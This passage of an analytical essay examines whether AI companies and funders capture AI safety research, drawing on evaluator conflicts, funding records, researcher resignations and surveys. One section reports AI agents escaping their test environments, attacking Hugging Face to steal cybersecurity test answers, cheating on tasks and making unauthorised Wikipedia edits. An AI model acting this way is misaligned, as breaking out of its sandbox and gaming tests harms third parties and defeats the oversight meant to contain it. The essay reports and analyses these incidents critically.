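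Bak-Coleman describes three cases. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company in the autumn of 2026. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the earlier job wasn't listed on the completed checklist. A researcher had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, and OpenAI credits them as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. That researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

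AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an interpretability company, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the investment but would not rule out the arrangement. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines have a stricter rule, under which a panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote.

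These criticisms are convincing when applied to a document but weaker when applied to what evaluators do. Bak-Coleman knows about the evaluator's job talks because METR disclosed them in its report, even though the checklist has no question about them. The Goodfire case shows only an investment and a contract, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, and there is no public sign that Anthropic controls anything. If a rival did have influence, it would presumably want harsh findings about OpenAI, whereas people usually fear that captured evaluators will be too lenient.

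### What a tie proves

METR's work on Anthropic shows why an evaluator's ties to a company are not enough to prove that its findings changed because of them. Former company staff work at METR, its engineers use free tokens, and one evaluator had been talking to Anthropic about a job. Even so, METR disagreed with the company on an important point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

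The disagreement is evidence that METR does not simply obey Anthropic. However, it provides little evidence about whether METR's ties to the company softened the review, because nobody knows what a group without those ties would have written. It is also unclear which finding would have suited Anthropic. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A report that the models may have crossed it casts doubt on the company's judgement about safety, but it is also a sign to investors that the technology is powerful, and METR published it two weeks before the flotation.

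METR depends on Anthropic for information more clearly than for money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains. METR's funding rules can't solve this problem, because a company can withhold information from an evaluator that has never taken its money.

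An evaluator's ties to industry should affect how much weight its reports get. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and that an evaluator without ties reports 80% of these flaws and never reports one that isn't there. It will clear 84 models, of which 4, or about 5%, are flawed. Now suppose that ties lead another evaluator to report only half of the flaws, still with no false reports. It will clear 90 models, of which 10, or about 11%, are flawed. A model cleared by the second evaluator is therefore more than twice as likely to be flawed, although the two evaluators' reports of flaws are equally reliable.

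These numbers are invented, and no one has measured how much ties change an evaluator's reports. The example still shows that disclosure matters even if every evaluator is honest, because a reader who doesn't know about a tie can't decide how far to discount good news. Readers can use a map like Bak-Coleman's to see where they might discount a report, but not by how much. Researchers could estimate the amount if several evaluators with different ties tested the same model and published their disagreements.

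### Objections from inside and from the left

Some people who take AI risk very seriously want effective altruism to play a smaller part. Williams, writing in the magazine *AI Frontiers* in November 2026, objects to the movement's ties to the AI industry and to its willingness to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. Public records can help test the first objection, which concerns money and careers. The second is about beliefs, and stricter funding rules would not address it, because a person with no shares in AI companies can still think that machines should succeed humanity.

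Davis criticises the same movement from the left in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Davis says effective altruism began with malaria nets but now mainly distributes money within a self-selecting community close to the technology industry, through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Effective altruists look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Davis argues that AI safety is not tractable at the moment, because no one has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and that a field containing a company worth $1.5 trillion is hardly neglected.

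The point about neglect is weak, because Anthropic's value reflects the profits investors expect and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on safety. Davis's point about research that helps the companies is stronger. Several kinds of safety research, including training with human feedback, have made models more useful without solving the problem they were meant to solve. A donor who pays for such work may be subsidising product development. This would serve the industry even if no company had asked for it and the donor's fortune had not come from AI.

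The charge that the movement funds itself is different from the charge of industry capture, and the two can conflict. If the money mostly supports members of a community, the community's tastes determine what gets studied, and the companies benefit only when those tastes happen to suit them. Davis's totals can't show which is happening because they show only how much went to each cause. Someone would have to look at individual grants and their results to distinguish useful projects from favors to friends.

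### The case for joining a company

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is an unusually full defence of the kind of career move that critics include in their maps. Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI. Carlsmith left to help Anthropic design the document that describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave.

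The main argument is that frontier AI companies can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that this probably outweighs its part in speeding up the race to build advanced AI. But the decision didn't depend on that judgement. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at companies more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and believes they are right to work there because their own work does good.

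A critic could accept all of this and still worry about the combined effect. If a hundred researchers each decide correctly that they can do slightly more good inside a company, the outside world loses a hundred potential critics and evaluators. Carlsmith discusses this concern, including the risks of groupthink and of people becoming less willing to criticise Anthropic, and admits to adding to the problem. Carlsmith replies that this job was a much better personal fit at Anthropic than anywhere else. That may be a good reason for one person to move, but everyone with a specialised offer could say the same.

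Carlsmith negotiated some protection for free speech. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval for writing specifically about the work there, but not for other writing about AI. The post is strong evidence that joining a company doesn't always silence people. In it, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Carlsmith acknowledges that informal pressure and the company's internal culture could still have an effect.

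The hardest question was whether Carlsmith should accept shares in the company. A reader commented that someone who judges whether an AI system is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially for a decision as costly as dropping out of the AI race, but planned to accept the equity for the time being. Carlsmith's reasons included the good that donations could do, financial security, family and the freedom to change careers later. An Anthropic employee added that they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for costly safety measures. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

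That exchange can't settle whether equity changes anyone's judgement, because introspection is poor evidence either way. The employee thought that friends, status and a wish to belong were stronger sources of bias than money. If so, paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove the most visible conflict of interest but leave these stronger biases in place.

Carlsmith published detailed views on AI risk before joining Anthropic, so readers can compare them with Carlsmith's later views. In the post, Carlsmith also describes specific disagreements with the company, such as being more concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. If those disagreements fade over the years, the cause could be the company's influence or something Carlsmith learned by working there. One career isn't enough to tell which, but comparing a few dozen researchers with equally clear records, including some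 who stayed outside industry, might be.

### Whether research follows money

If donors or companies direct the field, money should usually arrive in a research area before the papers do. The LessWrong dataset is an attempt to check this by comparing grants with the number of papers posted online. It divides its 323 events, from 2005 to June 2026, among 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions. The compiler concludes that money and research are poorly matched in time, with one often following the other by years.

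Interpretability seems to have grown with very little money. The number of papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, and the compiler calculates that the area received 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In governance, funding seems to have grown ahead of the publications, with grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. If these figures are taken at face value, donors had a chance to build up governance research but had little to do with the rise of interpretability.

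The interpretability figure is misleading, though, because the dataset leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and an area whose leading scientists work for a company would look unfunded in a list of grants. The figure is therefore compatible with the suspicion that Anthropic's leaders steered the field toward interpretability. Research on training with human feedback grew even faster, from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and the companies that needed it for their products had no reason to wait for a grant.

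The compiler also warns that the event counts partly reflect how thoroughly people searched. Recent years have more entries because their sources are easier to find, so an apparent burst of activity in 2024 may only reflect more record-keeping. Single grants can also distort the totals. Most of the jump in Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2017 came from the $30 million for OpenAI, so a researcher looking for a rise in papers two years later would be testing the effect of one grant.

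About 43% of the money in the dataset, $326 million of $764 million, went to building the field through fellowships, new institutes and similar programmes. These grants mostly pay for people and institutions rather than papers on a chosen topic. If funders shape AI safety through selection, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, much of their influence would come from deciding who enters the field, and comparing grants and papers by topic would miss it.

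Even a perfect record of when grants were made and papers published would not show whether funding influenced research or research influenced funding. Donors try to predict which areas are about to grow, so their money can arrive first without causing the growth. Researchers can also start work on a topic because they expect a grant, so papers can appear before the money that motivated them. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their choice of topics diverged over the next few years. Coefficient Giving and other large funders could make that possible by letting researchers study their rejected applications.

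## What documented cases show

When a company and a researcher fall out publicly, outsiders sometimes learn what happened to a particular paper or project, which they can't learn from grant records and job histories. In several disputes since 2020, researchers or critics have accused Google or OpenAI of pressuring them. Other cases suggest that industry has not captured the field, because employees openly criticised their employers or companies published embarrassing facts about themselves.

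### Pressure on researchers and critics

The best-known dispute comes from AI ethics. In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and colleagues inside and outside the company wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work and fell short of the company's standards.

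Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", such as analyzing faces or sorting people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Google justified the review in internal guidance on the grounds that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, legal or reputational problems.

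The review is stronger evidence of agenda capture than the dispute over Gebru's paper, because it covered whole subjects and Reuters had seen internal documents about it. The paper was still published, in March 2021, and became one of the best known in AI ethics. The research that the team never did may have been a larger loss. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

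In 2025 the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists about new limits on publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes the changes as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Google DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

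A company could embargo research papers to protect trade secrets, whatever the papers conclude. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more worrying allegation, that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. But researchers said it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that only wanted to beat its rival would have been glad to publish. Rivalry between companies sometimes brings unwelcome findings to light, but it seems not to have done so here.

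OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, says the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, which described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* includes OpenAI's reply that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

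Both accounts could be true, since a larger research programme can still avoid certain findings. According to WIRED's sources, OpenAI resisted forecasts of huge job losses, even though such forecasts make its product look powerful. This suggests that AI companies do not profit from every kind of alarm.

People who worked on catastrophic risks have also complained about limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, one of the last of OpenAI's early safety staff, gave these limits as one reason for leaving in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

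OpenAI has also used legal powers against outside critics. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reports in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In a statement that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered one at dinnertime. The subpoena demanded Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. The founder of another target, the Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover the group because of news reports about the dispute, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

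According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics, that sending a deputy is standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. However, Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit and that the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. Encode and the Midas Project deny that Musk funded them, and some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

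Kwon's explanation is plausible for questions about Musk's money, but it is harder to see why a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure required private messages about a state bill. The subpoenas are evidence of pressure on advocates rather than on research. They also don't fit the strong version of the capture claim very well, because several targets were campaigning for stricter AI rules, and a company that already directed that movement would have little need to subpoena it.

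The 2026 case closest to AI safety research is also the hardest to interpret. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company had not said what the information was or who received it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. The company defended the dismissals.

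Most companies would fire staff who leaked product plans. If the researchers instead passed on evidence of a danger that OpenAI was hiding, firing them would be a serious case of suppression. Even without knowing which it was, other researchers have learned that sharing information with an outside safety group can get them fired. This may make them more cautious, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

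### Employees who spoke out

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years working on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were caught in a race to build the technology first.

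Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic then supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and that developers can only nudge models toward better behaviour. In a reply quoted in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Anthropic said it had always been open about the risks and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

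The most informative part of these statements is the admission that there is no plan. Anthropic's leaders have long said that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who repeats the warning isn't defying them. Saying that the company doesn't know how to solve the problem is less convenient, particularly as it prepares to sell shares. Hubinger and Marks said so under their own names, which is good evidence that Anthropic's safety staff can discuss some of its weaknesses in public. But they were giving opinions about the future, which companies usually tolerate more easily than the release of internal data.

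David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

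Outsiders rely on launch reports like Robinson's to judge OpenAI's models, so this criticism carries more weight than a general warning about AI. But it is mainly about haste. A rushed safety report can miss a danger even when nobody has tried to hide it. More time would fix that problem, but it would not make the people who write the report any more independent of the company.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies also signed an open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that by September it had more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. That number shows that worry about the pace isn't limited to a few departing employees. The letter is weak evidence of whether the signatories could publish critical research, because they requested a policy and presented no findings about any company.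 Signing also carried less risk than resigning, since a company can't easily punish hundreds of its staff for a moderate request, and within two months Amodei and Altman were calling for slower progress themselves.

Some resignations give outsiders almost nothing to assess. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN (2026) notes that he didn't say why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma's remark could refer to a suppressed study, a product decision or something personal.

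### When companies report their own failures

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Anthropic reported similar incidents, in which agents got out of their test environments to cheat on tasks. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

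These disclosures can be read as signs of independence, since safety staff investigated their employer's failure, the company published the results, and outsiders published their own. But a story about an AI hacking its way out of a laboratory also advertises a very capable product. Coxon anticipated this suspicion about his own warning and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The Washington Times (2026) also quotes him as saying that many executives express more fear in private than to the press.

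Legal caution could also explain the disclosures. Hugging Face could have made the matter public itself, so OpenAI may not have been able to keep quiet. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and American law requires companies selling shares to tell investors about their risks. A company with no interest in candour or publicity might still have published a report because its lawyers advised it to.

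We have to tell these explanations apart by looking for details that a company seeking publicity would have left out, and OpenAI's report includes some. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, that it failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out, and that the agents had also entered an account at another, unnamed service. Disclosing the ignored alerts is better evidence of candour than announcing the attack, because the alerts only make OpenAI look careless while the attack makes its models look powerful. However, lawyers might also have wanted the alerts disclosed.

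Another test of a company's report is whether it is complete, which outsiders can sometimes check against their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites and found activity by OpenAI's agents, including unauthorised edits. Willison (2026) dates the first edits to about 12 May, more than six weeks before the alert in OpenAI's report, and mentions hundreds of thousands of queries to one of the foundation's databases. Either OpenAI knew about this activity and kept quiet, which would make its candour selective, or it didn't know and couldn't have given a full account of what its agents had done, however honest it was. In both cases, outsiders shouldn't assume that a frank report is complete.

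Who decides what to investigate also matters. After the attack, METR called for independently led inquiries into serious incidents, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A company that allowed this would give up control over which findings became public. It would hardly take that risk for publicity alone, so agreeing to such inquiries in advance would be strong evidence of independence.

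A company's decisions after publishing a report are also informative, because slowing down is a much greater sacrifice than publishing. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. But OpenAI also told journalists that on 28 August, two days after its report came out, it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Readers can cite the pauses as evidence that the disclosures were sincere, or the quick return to training as evidence that they were for show.

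In August OpenAI published unflattering information on its own terms, and by early October it had dismissed three people for allegedly giving information to a safety group without permission. Both actions are consistent with a company that accepts bad publicity as long as it controls the release. If OpenAI said what kind of information the three were accused of sharing, outsiders could judge whether it was protecting trade secrets or its reputation.

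### Patterns of capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues studied cases more systematically. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and combined their findings with earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. The resulting list has 27 patterns of corporate capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The patterns include lobbying, bribery, retaliation against whistleblowers, the funding of research, and "ethics washing", in which a company claims to protect ethics or safety but does little about either.

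Birhane and colleagues then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. The paper describes two sets of articles, although the team's online summary says all 100 appeared around four events. The team drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that they had shared in a private forum, and chose the other 75 by date. For these, they searched Google News for three periods that covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. From 24,629 results, they kept only Reuters stories, filtered these by words in the title, removed irrelevant ones by hand and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

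The researchers found 249 instances of capture in the articles they reviewed. The most common category was influence over knowledge and public debate. The next was evasion of the law, mainly by companies that disregarded laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour, or interpreted them in a disputed way. About half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that there is too much red tape (15).

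The researchers' choice of articles strongly affected these results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, the figures were 24% and 5%. The forum articles were already about capture, so unsurprisingly all 25 contained some. The title filter for the Reuters stories included the word "antitrust" and the names of several large companies, which probably increased the number of stories about legal disputes. It did not include "Anthropic", but a story about the company could still qualify through another word, such as "regulation".

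The patterns were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a careful catalogue, but a different team might well have reached a total quite different from 249.

Of the 75 Reuters stories, 64 contained at least one of the patterns, but some of the patterns are very broad. "Playing victim" covers industry complaints about unfair rules, and "government adopting industry framing" covers officials who repeat the industry's position and ignore others. Stories about AI regulation usually quote companies that object to it, so we would expect many of them to contain at least one pattern even if regulators were resisting industry pressure.

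Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any regulation. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but the number of cases can't establish that, so the conclusion depends on how serious the individual cases are. The study is mainly about regulation and public debate. Research funding is only one of the 27 patterns it lists, and the analysis doesn't test whether any research finding changed. The list could still help someone record pressure on AI safety researchers consistently.

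### Why cases don't give a rate

The review at Google shows that companies sometimes try to influence what their scientists write, and the statements by Hubinger and Marks show that safety staff can sometimes criticise their employer in public. A single good case like these can refute a sweeping claim, but even many cases cannot show how often either of these things happens.

Successful pressure on researchers is usually invisible, because a scientist who drops a paper has little reason to tell a journalist and may have signed an agreement not to. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he forfeited shares that made up 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign a promise not to disparage the company, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Most people would probably have signed, though OpenAI later dropped such terms. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety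 of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year, as people individually gave up. The reasons are publicly known for only a few of those who left.

All the cases of pressure described here come from Google and OpenAI. This could mean that other companies interfere less, that their staff are more loyal, or that fewer reporters cover them. The number of reported cases doesn't show how often a company blocks papers, because it also depends on how many authors go public. If two companies each review 1,000 papers a year, the first might block 100 and see 2% of the affected authors go public, while the second blocks 10 and sees 20% go public. Newspapers would then report two cases at each company, although the first blocks ten times as many papers.

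The evidence of independence is just as selective. A resignation with a warning about human extinction makes news around the world, while a critical paper that passes company review without trouble does not. Many researchers may work for years without interference and never have a reason to say so. Others may stay silent out of fear, and the two groups look the same from outside.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need companies' records of how many papers staff submitted for review, on which topics, and how many the companies approved, changed, delayed or refused. Even those records would not include projects that scientists never started because they expected trouble, which the former OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer described.

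## What surveys and experiments show

Surveys can reach researchers who never resign in public or talk to a journalist, and experiments can show whether one thing causes another. Both are relevant to the dispute over why AI companies warn that their own products could be catastrophic, a dispute that became much louder in the autumn of 2026.

### Three alleged motives

In October 2026 Alexander answered commentators who thought the warnings were a trick to raise share prices. They variously thought the companies wanted to advertise their product's power, distract people from present harms, or win rules that shut out rivals. Alexander says the last theory is the most popular. The reasoning is that if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments might trust a few well-connected companies with it and ban everyone else.

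These plans would conflict because customers and legislators read the same news. Advertising works only if customers are more impressed than frightened, but shutting out rivals requires legislators to be frightened enough to act.

Alexander calls all the theories clearly false for three reasons: experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as concerned as those with ties, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The first two reasons help show whether companies are sincere about the danger or made it up, but a company can also benefit from a sincere belief.

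### How worried other researchers are

Alexander's main evidence about unaffiliated experts is a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that every participant had published at a top AI venue, and Alexander says that most were academics without a company affiliation. Over half of the participants thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or an equally lasting and serious loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

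AI Impacts has asked researchers almost identical questions since 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes the method of the 2023 survey and says the others are very similar. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The team offered payment and sent many reminders, and 15% of those contacted took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results from these 2,778 researchers.

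The team randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about extinction. About half received the plainest version, which asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Another version limited the question to the next hundred years. The third asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers clearly depended on the wording.

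The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance also depended on the question's wording, ranging from 38% to 51% in the 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, journal version). Alexander's "over half" could therefore reflect a real rise in concern by 2024, or it could come from the wording that produces the highest answers.

Grace considers the forecasts rough estimates rather than reliable predictions. This does little to weaken Alexander's argument, which requires only that the researchers are worried, whether or not they are right.

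### Who answers surveys about AI

If worried people are more likely to reply, a survey will exaggerate how worried the field is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

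Grace has a good reply to the suspicion that activists drove the results of the 2023 survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median risk of 5%. People who found the topic silly may still have ignored the invitation. But even if the 85% who didn't take part were only half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, between 22% and 29% of everyone contacted would still put it that high, which is too many to call a fringe.

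Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is one of several criticisms of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who work in science and technology studies at University College London, give a more detailed criticism in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as forecasters and gave them no chance to frame their concerns differently. In June and July 2024 they ran their own survey with the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk, fewer than were about malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

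The 3% figure for existential risk somewhat understates concern about advanced AI, because O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). One answer could fall into several categories, so the five together come to about 12% at most, which is still a small minority.

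The two teams also criticise each other's samples. Grace says the London survey had a response rate of 4%, which counts only the 4,260 people whose answers the London team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations. The London rate is well below AI Impacts' 15% when both are counted the same way.

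The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Both teams surveyed published AI researchers in 2024, yet a journalist could use one survey to report that researchers fear extinction and the other to report that they hardly think about it. The results differ because the teams chose different questions, and agenda capture would also work through the choice of questions.

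Grace also answers the charge that the survey is biased to please its funders. Grace writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that funders influenced the team, but funders may still have chosen to support researchers whose views they already shared.

### Company researchers and everyone else

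Alexander's claim that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" requires a comparison with industry experts, which a survey made up mostly of academics doesn't provide. AI Impacts made that comparison in 2023, and Grace reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5% in both industry and academia. This only weakly supports Alexander's claim. "Industry" includes researchers at many firms that don't build frontier models, so we can infer little from it about the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI in particular. Two groups can also have the same median even if one has many more members who are extremely worried.

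O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. We would expect the opposite if working in industry generally made people raise the alarm. None of the researchers in firms named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities. These numbers are tiny, which weakens any argument by critics that the difference reflects what companies prefer to ignore. At the universities' rate, at most about 17 researchers in firms would have given that answer.

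In the same survey, a majority of researchers agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. About three quarters of the researchers worked in universities, where people may resent richer competitors, and they were judging AI research in general, not safety research specifically. Still, the opinion is clearly not confined to a few professional critics.

Frontier company staff do seem to differ from academics on one important question, which is whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, of whom 11 worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the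 academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

This disagreement matters because the companies' recent warnings rely heavily on the idea. Company researchers may have believed it because they could see unreleased models or had a financial reason to, or they may have joined a frontier company because they already believed it. The interviews can't separate these explanations. They also can't show what most researchers think, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the team found ten of them through personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme.

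Experts who are more familiar with the field's ideas also tend to be more worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Safety researchers may think this shows that people worry once they understand the arguments, while a critic may think people pick up the community's fears as they learn its vocabulary. Worried people may also be more likely to read about safety, in which case the reading didn't cause the worry.

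Alexander also names individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, have warned of catastrophe, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to do so. LeCun now runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. His case shows that people with a company to promote don't always raise the alarm.

Other names on Alexander's list, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, are former company staff. Leaving removes most of the financial motive, particularly for those who gave up shares, but they may have got their beliefs from the same community as their former colleagues. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so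 it isn't obvious which side of the comparison he belongs on.

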